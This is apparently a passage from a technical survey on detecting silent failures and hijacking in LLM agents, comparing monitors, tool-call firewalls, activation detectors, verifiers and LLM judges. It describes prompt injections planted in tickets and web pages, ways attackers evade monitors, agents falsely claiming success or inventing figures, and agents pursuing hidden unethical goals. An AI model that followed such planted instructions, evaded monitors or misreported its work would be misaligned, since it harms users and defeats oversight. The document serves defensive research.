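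The monitor needs time to accumulate evidence, and many failing runs end too soon. Across 1,002 runs with injected faults, the detection rate of Dubey's monitor was 9 percentage points higher than that of a simpler distance measure without memory when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, and 40 points higher when nine or more did. On 1,882 runs that another team had collected, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random flagging would catch. In these data, 61% of the failing runs ended within three steps of going wrong.

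### Permitted sequences of tool calls

An agent with a narrow job calls its tools in a small number of patterns, even though the text it writes varies widely. Security researchers have used the same kind of regularity in conventional programs, whose normal behavior shows up in short sequences of requests to the operating system. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies this idea in a behavioral firewall for agents, which blocks any tool call that does not fit the agent's past behavior.

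The firewall first compiles sound traces into an automaton, a list of states with the permitted moves between them. A state consists of the current tool and up to three tools called before it. For every state, the compiler records which tools came next and with what arguments. It discards states with fewer than three recorded continuations, because so few examples say little about normal arguments. It then sets limits on the arguments for each remaining move:

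- A number must lie within the observed range, widened by 5% at each end.
- A text must have an embedding close to the center of the observed texts.
- An argument with a fixed set of values, or a sensitive one such as a file path, must exactly match a value from the sound traces.

When the agent is live, the firewall looks up each call before it executes and either allows or blocks it. It does not score the run as a whole. In Dang's example, a customer-service agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an e-mail. An attacker plants an instruction in the ticket telling the agent to send an e-mail to an outside address immediately.

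| Tools called so far | Next call | In the sound traces? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | read_ticket | Yes | Allow |
| read_ticket | write_summary | Yes | Allow |
| read_ticket | send_email | No | Block |
| read_ticket, write_summary | send_email | Yes | Allow if the address and text are within limits |

The automaton for a customer-service agent with 15 tools had 450 states, and an average of only 1.8 tools could follow each state. The median lookup took 2.2 milliseconds. In three structured jobs (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration), 2.2% of attacks succeeded with the firewall, compared with 79.0% without one and 12.8% with one that examined each call separately. Attacks succeeded more often against agents whose work is less predictable (8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent), because the firewall permits more when the recorded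 normal behavior is more varied.

Including more preceding tools in each state can block more attacks, but it can also cause more legitimate tasks to fail. Dang tested the firewall against attacks that begin with several legitimate calls. All of these attacks succeeded with one preceding tool in the state, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Using four raised the share of legitimate tasks that failed from 2.0% to 3.2%, and using five raised it to 7.1%. Longer histories spread the same traces over more states, so more legitimate states fall below the minimum count of three. The 2.0% is uncertain because Dang set aside only 100 sound traces for measuring false positives, and two failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%.

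The rebooking run from the first section shows how such a failure could happen. The agent looked up a reservation and then changed it twice in a row. If fewer than three of the trusted runs contained that sequence, the compiler would discard it and the firewall would block the reference solution. The firewall can also miss omissions, such as when an agent reads the ticket and then stops. Dang's automaton has no required final state, so it permits the beginning of any permitted sequence.

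An attacker can also stay inside the permitted patterns. Malicious arguments reworded with synonyms got past the limits on text in 18% of attempts, so Dang requires exact matches for sensitive arguments. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records where each argument came from. Two runs may call the same tools in the same order and differ only in whether the user typed an e-mail address or the agent copied it from an untrusted web page. A graph linking each argument to its source distinguishes these runs, which are identical in a record of tool names.

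Graphs can also represent teams of agents. In *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), agents and tools are nodes, and the messages and tool calls between them are edges. The monitor looks for an agent that exceeds its role, a message that carries planted instructions, and a path through several agents that matches a known attack. The researchers decided against treating every unexpected path as a potential attack because it would produce too many false positives. The monitor instead relies on language-model judges and a library of attack paths that security experts review, so it is only partly a detector of departures from normal behavior. The researchers demonstrated it on an e-mail assistant and on Microsoft's Magentic-One system but did not measure error rates.

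Loops are the only pattern a detector can find without trusted runs, by comparing a run with itself. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, looked for loops that cost money without making progress. Their method first searches the ordered record of operations for sequences that recur unusually often. It then embeds the outputs of related steps and confirms a loop only if two outputs are nearly identical in meaning.

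They tested this on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 of which contained an unproductive loop. Repetition alone gave a precision of 0.30, because agents often have good reason to repeat an operation. Similarity alone gave 0.16. Combining the two gave a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.86, or about 49 loops caught and 30 false alarms. Many of the errors from similarity came from share-price data, because long lists of prices for two different companies have almost the same embedding. They chose the thresholds that scored best on these labeled runs, so performance on new runs would probably be lower.

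### Distance in the agent's activations

Operators with access to the model's activations can measure a run's distance from normal runs in the activations instead of in the text or tool calls. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, by Naagarajan and Streif, tests such a detector on SILENT-Bench, a collection of airline and retail runs from τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-bench), which measures success by the final state of the database.

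The detector records the activations in the model's last layer just before the agent acts, which gives a list hₜ of d numbers for step t. For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. Across all steps of the trusted runs, the detector computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The score of a new step is

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖₂ / √d

The formula converts each number to standard deviations from its mean, squares these values, averages them and takes the square root. A typical step scores about 1. A run's score is the maximum of zₜ over its steps rather than the average, because one abnormal step is enough to make a run suspect. The detector flags the run if its score exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of the trusted runs' scores, where α is the accepted false-positive rate.

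A small example with only two activations shows the calculation. Suppose the trusted steps have means of 1.0 and −2.0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0, and a new run has three steps:

| Step | Activations | Standard deviations from the mean | zₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, −2.0 | 1, 0 | √(1/2) = 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5, −1.0 | −1, 1 | √(2/2) = 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.5, −4.0 | 3, −2 | √(13/2) = 2.55 |

The run's score is 2.55. Suppose ten trusted runs scored 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.7. With α at 10%, one of the ten may exceed the threshold, so the threshold is 1.9 and the detector flags the new run. An operator who wanted no false alarms among the trusted runs would have to raise the threshold to 2.7 and would then miss the new run.

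The main comparison covers 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded and served as trusted runs. When the detector scored a trusted run, it used a reference that excluded that run, to keep the test fair.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | 95% interval | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in activations | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
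| Loops (after George and colleagues) | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unusual tool sequences (after He and colleagues) | 0.619 | 0.565–0.670 | – | – |
| Distance in text embedding | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

Activations detected failures best, but counting steps did almost as well on the airline tasks and takes almost no computation. The activation score also partly reflects length, because the maximum of many numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of a few, so a long run tends to score higher even if every step is normal. Adjusting for transcript length lowered the AUROC for activations from 0.787 to 0.679. Length alone is unreliable, since failing runs were longer than successful ones on the airline tasks but slightly shorter on the retail tasks. A language-model judge, covered in the next section, reached an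 AUROC of only 0.433 with the one prompt tested.

The detectors for loops and unusual tool sequences are reconstructions of the published methods, and the test does not suit them well. Most failures in this collection are omissions, in which the agent typically looks something up, gives up and passes the customer to a human. Only 27% of the failing runs contained a repeated tool call or transition for a loop detector to find.

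The text embedding's result depends heavily on how the runs were produced. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. In a smaller set of 165 runs with GPT-4o as the customer, the text embedding had an AUROC of 0.805 and activations had 0.781. In a comparable set with an open model as the customer, the text embedding's AUROC fell to 0.547, while that of activations rose to 0.810. An operator who tests a text-based detector with simulated customers may therefore get a very different result with real ones.

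A stricter test excluded every run in which a tool had returned an error and used a different pool of 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC for activations was 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720, and the text embedding's performance was indistinguishable from chance. The 0.624 figure is more relevant to silent failures in the full sense of the term. It means that a random failure ranks above a random success only about five times in eight.

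It is also unclear how far the results apply to other agents. The agent was a small model that failed 596 of 660 runs, and the detector mostly had to recognize when the agent gave up. On arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across several models. In one of those tests, the text embedding did slightly better than activations.

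A single mean for all steps describes normal runs crudely, because the first step of a run differs from the last. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead train a model on 100 successful runs to learn how activations usually change as a run proceeds, then score each step by its distance from that expected path. They designed the method to find the bad step in runs already known to have failed, so their results do not show how well it would separate failed runs from successful ones.

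### Calibrating on trusted runs

The description of normal behavior applies only to one agent doing one kind of work. Dubey fitted a monitor to runs by Qwen2.5-7B and applied it unchanged to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools. AUROC fell to 0.527, barely above chance, and the monitor raised alerts on 75% of sound runs. After recalibration on sound Llama runs, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.885.

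Activations are even more specific to one model, since a position in the list has no shared meaning across models. Smaller changes do less damage. When the SILENT-Bench agent began choosing words more randomly, AUROC on the airline tasks fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and recalibration brought it back to 0.814. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends calibrating separately for each deployment and checking the calibration periodically. An update to the model, the instructions or the tools is an obvious time for a check. If Dang's firewall blocks a legitimate call, a person can approve it, and the next nightly compilation adds it to the permitted behavior.

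Ranking runs takes few trusted examples. On an earlier set of SILENT-Bench runs, AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 as the number of trusted runs fell from 21 to 5. Setting a threshold takes many more. With 64 trusted runs, each one represents 1.6% of the total, which is too coarse to set a false-positive rate of 1%. Even with a target of 10%, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5% to 19% if the runs are independent. On one set of ordinary runs, Dubey found that a monitor calibrated under matching conditions still raised false alarms on 36% of the sound ones. When failures are rare, errors of this size determine how many alerts are worth reading, as a later section explains.

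Some agents succeed too rarely to provide a reference. Qwen2.5-7B completed 3 of 50 airline tasks, too few for the SILENT-Bench detector.

Operators also have to know which runs succeeded, which is difficult when failures are silent. If they trust every run that ended without a complaint, some failures will enter the reference. The SILENT-Bench study deliberately mixed failures into the trusted set. When failures made up 30% of the set, AUROC for activations stayed at about 0.84 to 0.85, while AUROC for the text embedding fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation method was probably unaffected because it averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run are normal. The text method computes one embedding per run, so the apology and handover in each failed run become part of the reference.

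Random contamination is easier to tolerate than deliberate contamination. An attacker who can influence the agent while the operator is collecting traces of normal runs could get a malicious sequence included in the permitted behavior. Dang assumes that this does not happen and recommends collecting the traces in an isolated environment or from curated tasks.

### Failures that look normal

Better calibration cannot remove the main limit of these methods, which is that they cannot distinguish a kind of failure from sound runs if both produce the same distribution of measurements. Any score and threshold will flag the same share of both, so recall equals the false-positive rate and AUROC is 0.5.

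When failures only partly resemble normal runs, a detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference in how often any set of measurements occurs in each group. If it is 0.1 and the operator accepts 1% false positives, no detector using those measurements can catch more than 11% of the failures.

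Dubey's results come close to this limit. On ATBench, an outside collection of safe and unsafe runs, the monitor caught 51% of the cases where an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those where it gave inaccurate information. When an agent made up a number, the monitor's score didn't rise, because inventing a number involves the same kind of step as reporting a real one. The monitor also missed all seven runs in which the agent silently stopped early, though a simple check for an empty final step caught them.

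On failures that arose without injected faults, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to score failed runs as more normal than successful ones. This may be because an agent doing a job properly sometimes hits errors, retries and changes course, while one that skips the work has a smoother run.

The e-mail assistant that He and colleagues studied has the same problem with attacks. A reply manipulated by an attacker passes through the same agents and tools, in the same order, as a legitimate automatic reply. Only the content differs, so their monitor has to examine the messages.

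Detecting such failures requires evidence about whether the work is correct, which a profile of normal behavior does not contain. To detect invented figures, Dubey recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the results the tools returned and checks that the agent made every required call. Recalculation alone caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 sound runs. On the same runs, the one-class monitor caught 54% of the failures and raised false alarms on 17% of the sound runs.

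## Detecting failures with trained verifiers and language-model judges

A verifier, which is a model trained on runs labeled sound or failed, can provide evidence about whether an agent's work is correct. So can a judge, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess the run. Training a verifier requires many labeled failures, while a judge requires none but can only assess what it is shown.

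### Training a verifier on artificial failures

Labeled failures are scarce, so Liu and colleagues created their own by introducing three types of anomaly into sound runs. The runs came from AgentBank, a public collection of agent runs in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied AI (where the agent acts in a simulated physical environment). A model checked the reasoning in 37,625 runs, and the researchers kept the 34,436 that passed.

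| Type | What goes wrong | How the researchers produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | The agent reasons wrongly or takes a wrong action | Replace the reasoning in one step with a flawed thought, or change the tool or its arguments |
| Process inefficiency | The agent finishes the task but wastes steps | Insert a loop or a plausible detour |
| Unwarranted continuation | The agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished | Remove a necessary tool, or insert a message that the task is complete and have the agent ignore it |

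They call the method perturb-and-complete. Suppose a correct run looks up a customer, finds a flight on May 12, books it and confirms the booking. The perturbation changes the date in the booking call to May 21. A strong language model then writes the rest of the run to fit the error, for example by confirming a flight on May 21. Because the researchers chose the step, they know where the error is without paying anyone to find it. Annotators who reviewed 500 of the runs agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled step in 94.5%.

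The method produced 31,742 anomalous runs. The TrajBench dataset pairs each of these with its original, for a total of 63,484 runs on 13 tasks. The hand-labeled TRAIL collection has 148 runs.

The verifier, TrajAD, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to them:

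h = (W₀ + BA)x

Here x is the input to a layer and h is its output. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. A 1,000 × 1,000 W₀ contains a million weights, while B and A together contain only 16,000 at the rank of 8 used here. Training fits on one graphics processor. The trained verifier takes a run as input, outputs "Normal" or "Anomaly", and identifies and describes the first wrong step.

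| Model | Training on TrajBench | Macro-F1 | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (4 billion parameters) | Yes | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | No | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini (4 billion) | No | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Exact localization requires the right step number and an error description that resembles the reference. The researchers added the description requirement because models could reach about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

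Training clearly helps a small model. We don't know whether TrajAD would beat a large one, because all the baselines had between 4 and 8 billion parameters and were given no examples. TrajAD misclassifies about 17% of runs. That may be tolerable when half the runs are anomalous, but if an agent rarely fails, most of the alarms its operator receives would be false.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the verifier had merely memorized its domains by training a version without embodied-AI runs and then evaluating it on such runs. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with training on that domain (83.8%) and well above the untrained model's 70.9%. Exact localization transferred less well, at 38.3% versus 52.5% when the training included that domain.

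This result is encouraging, but the verifier could have learned to detect changes in writing style instead of errors. In an anomalous run, a language model wrote everything after the perturbed step, whereas the sound run comes entirely from AgentBank. A change in style could therefore reveal both that a run is anomalous and which step was perturbed. The held-out domain doesn't rule this out because the same procedure generated its anomalies, but a test on naturally occurring failures would.

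Liu and colleagues intend TrajAD to run alongside the agent and read the run so far at fixed intervals. If it reports an error at step 12, for example, the software stops the agent, restores the environment to its state after step 11 and lets the agent try again, which saves repeating the first 11 steps. They describe this rollback but did not test it. Rollback requires an environment that can be restored, and TrajAD must find the right step, which it does for about half of the anomalies. Software can restore a programmer's working folder but can't undo a sent e-mail or a completed bank transfer. Rollback is therefore least useful for critical failures, unless the verifier runs before the action takes effect.

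### Small classifiers for false success

A trained detector can be far simpler than TrajAD. Advani trained several to distinguish real successes from false ones, in which the agent claims to have done something it has not. The simplest counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across runs, and adds up a learned score for each. It reached an AUROC of 0.849 on tasks absent from the training data, compared with 0.827 for a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters.

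Advani identified false successes partly by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in the closing message, so the classifier behind these numbers might simply have learned the labeling rule. But a version trained on everything except the closing message scored 0.924, nearly as high as the 0.934 for a version trained on the closing message alone, so most of the signal must also be present in the rest of the run. Both scores come from an easier test in which tasks could recur.

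The main weakness is that the vocabulary is specific to one kind of work. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. An operator can collect that many examples of a common failure in a few weeks, but may never see that many examples of a critical failure.

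### Judging each action

Some judges check a run after every action. One is AlignmentCheck, an open-source tool from Meta that *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) described as still experimental. It looks for agents that have been hijacked, usually by instructions planted in something they read. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, a language model compares the agent's behavior with the user's stated objective, using a prompt that contains a few worked examples.

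For each action, the judge receives the user's request and the actions so far, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It answers in three parts: an observation about what the agent did, a thought about whether this fits the request, and a conclusion of true or false. In a sample from Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, an agent books an appointment and sends a confirmation as requested, then tries to attach a malicious file to the e-mail. The judge writes that the attachment has nothing to do with the task and concludes "True". The software then asks a person to decide.

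The planted instruction in the support ticket from the previous section would produce something like this, if the user had asked for a summary by e-mail to a manager:

| Latest action | Judge's reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket (4417) | The agent needs the ticket to summarize it | False |
| send_email (to an outside address) | The user asked for a summary to the manager, and this is a different recipient | True |

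A single "True" flags the whole run, so the judge has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer run. The next section shows how quickly this risk grows.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied the released prompt to recorded runs. Their version shows the judge the name and arguments of each tool call but none of the tools' outputs. This protects the judge from being misled directly by instructions planted in a web page, but it also prevents the judge from noticing when a tool returns an empty record or a wrong total.

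The verdict depends considerably on which model judges. Abbasi and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose verdicts on whole runs agreed with a kappa of 0.69. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also refused to answer 174 times on one benchmark. The released software flags any step that gets no usable answer, so these refusals became alerts and raised the false-positive rate from 2.8% to 3.8%. On that benchmark, both models ranked hijacked runs well above sound ones, although most of Llama's alerts would be false if attacks were rare (a later section covers these results).

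A judge of this kind is unlikely to detect ordinary incompetence. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documentation describes a similar check, and its list of things the check does not flag includes partial answers and ineffective responses. An agent that falsely reports a refund has not pursued a foreign goal. The agent in the rebooking example has not done so either, since the customer wanted the upgrade and was willing to pay for it. A judge that compares actions only with the customer's request will approve that agent's actions even if the airline's policy forbids them.

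### Judging whether the task succeeded

To find ordinary failures, an operator can give a judge the complete run and ask whether the agent succeeded. The results so far are poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested Mistral-Small-24B, a mid-sized open model, as a judge on the 660 SILENT-Bench runs from the previous section. When asked for a failure score from 0 to 100, the model gave 100 to 640 runs, including all 64 successful ones, and 0 to the other 20.

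Scores that hardly vary cannot rank runs, so Naagarajan and Streif asked the judge for a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability it assigned to failure. This gave an AUROC of 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501. On average, the judge assigned a slightly higher probability of failure to successful runs (0.955) than to failed ones (0.937). The test used one judge and one prompt, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

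Advani tested how well GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could each separate false successes from real ones in τ²-bench runs under five conditions.

| What the judge received | Best AUROC of the five models |
|---|---|
| The full run | 0.576 |
| The run without its closing message | 0.640 |
| The full run and a checklist of completion criteria | 0.576 |
| Only the user's requests and the tools' outputs | 0.605 |
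| The full run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |

In a sixth condition, three of the models also received the benchmark's specification of the task, which the agent did not have. The best result was 0.632. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65.

Removing the closing message gave the best result, which suggests that the message was misleading the judges. Advani found further evidence of this by having the judges assess false successes alongside runs in which the agent admitted failure. Since all of these runs failed, a perfect judge would rank the two groups equally and score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, so they consistently rated failed runs higher when the agent claimed success.

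Advani also reports that the judges scored no better than 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, and interprets this as the same weakness. But that test contained only failed runs; the agent falsely claimed success in some and admitted failure in others. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5, so the AppWorld score is little evidence of whether judges miss failures. The τ²-bench results don't have this problem.

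A misleading message only partly explains why a judge might miss a failure. Success on SILENT-Bench depends on the state of the database, and some tasks require no change to it, so a correct run and an abandoned one can both end with a transfer to a human. If the transcript is the same in both cases, a better judge would not help.

It is less clear how far the first problem persists in newer models. Advani's judges were mostly older than the agents they assessed, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than both. A more capable judge might detect that the agent never called the refund tool, but it still could not detect a change that the trace doesn't record.

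### Giving the judge access to the final state

The obvious remedy is to check what the agent actually changed. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of scoring 120 runs in which agents operated desktop software. A hand-written program that read the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113 runs, while a language-model judge that saw the agent's trace and parts of the screen agreed on 95. The gap was much smaller on single checklist items (97.3% against 92.2% agreement), but a task has several items, and one wrong answer can change the task's verdict.

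Such a program checks only the places specified in advance. If it checks one folder for a stolen file, an agent that copies the file to another folder passes. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) instead gave a language model read-only tools to search the environment for damage. They looked for harm rather than task failure.

They illustrate the idea with an agent that e-mails a presentation to a group, as requested. The trace looks routine, but one of the recipients is outside the company. A judge can discover this only if it has access to the group's membership list.

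In the experiment, one judge saw only the trace and another saw only the final state. Both returned a verdict on 127 runs in which harm had occurred.

| Environment | Harmful runs | Trace judge | State judge | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| OS-Harm (general computer use) | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |
| All | 127 | 60% | 78% | 86% |

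The overall advantage of the state judge depends on the mix of environments. It is largest in the browser, where a click in the trace shows little about its effect. On OS-Harm the trace judge did slightly better, perhaps partly because human annotators had labeled those runs from the trace. Several harms there also left no mark on the environment, as when an agent followed a planted instruction but changed nothing. The state judge also had trouble with deletions, because without an earlier copy it could not tell a deleted file from one that never existed.

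Access to the state also led to more false alarms. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trace judge flagged 6, the state judge flagged 14, and at least one of the two flagged 15. The state judge gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs.

Setia and colleagues found that a single judge with both the trace and the tools caught 69% of the harms on OS-Harm, while two separate judges together caught 77%. With the trace available, the combined judge investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run compared with 24.1 for the state-only judge.

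Task instructions can also slant that account. In a small test, the agent's actions and their results stayed the same, but the instructions sometimes opened with a statement that everything was authorized. The trace judge caught four of six harmful runs without that statement and only one of six with it. The state judge caught all six either way. Six runs per condition are too few for a firm conclusion, but anyone who can write the agent's instructions could add such a statement.

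For some tasks, reading the final state is not enough, and the judge has to redo part of the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines agents that carry out research projects and may report a number in the wrong units or a result computed on toy data. Its judge can run programs in a sandboxed shell, isolated from other systems, and recalculates suspicious figures when this takes little compute. The judge must support its claims with line numbers, file names or exact values, and an automatic checker penalizes vague reports. These measures guard against the judge inventing an error or skipping the verification.

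### Predicting a failure before it happens

All of these judges assess what an agent has already done. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell from an agent's preparations that it is about to do something unethical. The benchmark has 1,000 short runs from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The runs come in pairs with the same task, and in one run of each pair the agent has a hidden objective. In one such run, the agent is organizing PhD admissions, and its hidden objective is to favor candidates with ties to certain faculty. It publishes criteria, adjusts the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how well applicants fit with faculty members. Each step is defensible on its own. The judge sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the run will end.

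| Predictor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Human annotators (on a sample) | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 |
| Flagging every run | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.588 |
| Qwen3Guard safety classifiers | 0.175–0.261 |

GPT-5-mini also generated the runs, so its score may be inflated. The safety classifiers did badly because they detect openly harmful content, which these excerpts do not contain. The Qwen3 models did worse with reasoning. In their reasoning traces, they often judged each step separately or accepted a formal procedure as evidence of good intentions.

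The human result is not very reliable. Annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.464 (like kappa, this measures agreement corrected for chance). Two people who were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach about 0.64 on a balanced set. The researchers also excluded annotators with an F1 below 0.3, which raises the average. People probably do well at this task, but how much they outperform the best models is uncertain.

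F1 on a balanced set also gives a misleading ranking for live use. Gemma3-27B scores higher than GPT-5.4 in the table because it misses fewer unethical runs (14% against 31%). But if only 8% of runs were unethical, about 65% of Gemma3-27B's alerts would be false, while GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test. The 8% is a stand-in based on the share of malicious requests that users send to chatbots, and agents may behave unethically far less often.

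This type of prediction works only if early steps show some sign of the later harm. A scheme to rig admissions requires preparation, which may be visible in those steps. But when an agent deletes the wrong folder because it has lost track of its location, the first sign of trouble may be the delete command itself. To prevent such accidents, software has to hold the dangerous command and check it before it runs.

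### Cost, latency and two-stage designs

Judges are slow compared with most of the detectors in the previous section.

| Detector | Time per run or check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advani's word classifier | About 1 millisecond | Negligible |
| Dang's firewall | 2.2 milliseconds per tool call | Negligible |
| Trajectory Guard | 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor | Negligible |
| One call to a judge (Advani) | About 4 seconds | Not reported |
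| State judge with DeepSeek (Setia and colleagues) | 148 seconds | $0.04 |
| State judge with GPT-4.1 (Setia and colleagues) | 91 seconds | $0.51 |

Checking every action requires a judge to process more tokens than checking once at the end, because each call includes all the earlier actions. If an action takes 200 tokens to describe, a judge processes 8,000 tokens to read a 40-step run once, but 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000 tokens to read the run so far after each step, not counting the instructions.

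A common way to reduce the cost is to have a cheap detector examine every run and send only the suspicious ones to a judge. The table below shows the estimated effect for an operator with 10,000 runs a day. It uses the $0.51 state judge and the recall Advani measured for a word-based classifier at three flag rates, and assumes the judge detects 80% of the failures it receives.

| Share of runs sent to the judge | Failures that reach the judge | Failures caught overall | Daily cost of judging |
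|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 41% | $250 |
| 10% | 72% | 58% | $510 |
| 20% | 89% | 71% | $1,010 |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | $5,070 |

The judge reviews only the runs that the first stage flags, so overall recall cannot exceed the first stage's recall. Whether this matters depends on the cost of a missed failure. If ten of the 10,000 daily runs fail, judging every run instead of a fifth of them catches about 0.9 more failures a day for an extra $4,060, or roughly $4,600 per additional failure. That is worth spending to catch a wrongly deleted customer database, but not a misfiled support ticket.

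The second stage also needs better evidence than the first. Combining Advani's classifier with the best judge that read only text raised AUROC from 0.834 to just 0.855, but a judge that can also query the database can contribute more.

Two detectors can instead run in sequence, with the second examining whatever the first lets through. This catches more failures but saves little money. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a travel agent that opens a blog containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. PromptGuard 2, which Meta calls a fast, lightweight text classifier, scans the page and discards it if it detects an attack. If PromptGuard 2 misses the attack, the second detector, AlignmentCheck, may still stop the agent when it begins to summarize the chat history instead of planning the trip.

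For critical failures, the best first stage may be a simple list of dangerous tools. A rule that sends every payment, deletion and outgoing e-mail to a judge will not miss a payment that looks normal. It also skips the many harmless lookups, so a delay of several seconds per check is easier to accept. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a system that concentrates its checks on high-impact actions in this way. A language model checks whether the tool suits the current subtask and whether the arguments have a source in the run. One of the checks hides the proposed action from the model so that it does not simply find reasons to approve it. An agent's failure to act triggers no such check, so the operator still needs to examine the finished run in some way.

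An expensive judge can also be useful without running live. Setia and colleagues recommend running theirs once over a large set of test tasks, looking at the cases where it disagrees with the existing automatic checks, and writing a new check by hand for each harm those checks missed. The new checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time.

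## Setting an accuracy target when failures are rare

A detector that catches 90% of failures and flags only 1% of sound runs would outperform most of the detectors described so far. Whether an operator can use it depends on how often the failures occur. Suppose an agent completes a million runs a year and 100 of them end in a critical failure, such as a wrongly deleted customer account. If all other runs count as sound, the detector produces these results:

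| | Critical failures | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%, so about one alert in 112 is real. The detector's accuracy is 99.0%. A detector that never raised an alert would misclassify only the 100 failures, so its accuracy would be 99.99%.

### The base-rate formula

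The result depends on three numbers: the prevalence π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. Failures that trigger an alert make up a share πR of all runs, and sound runs that trigger one make up a share (1 − π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the example, πR is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 and (1 − π)F is 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999, which again gives 0.9%.

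The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a run is a critical failure are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies the odds by R/F, which is 90 here, so they become 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The alert is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that the run is still probably not a critical failure.

Improving recall barely helps. A detector that caught all 100 failures would still have a precision of only 1%, while one with a tenth of the false-positive rate would reach 8%. Solving the formula for F gives the false-positive rate needed for a chosen precision P:

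F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate F must be 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 sound runs. For nine in ten to be real, F must be 0.001%. An operator who sets the alert threshold from trusted runs alone would need more than 11,000 of them to expect even one above the threshold that gives an F of 0.009%.

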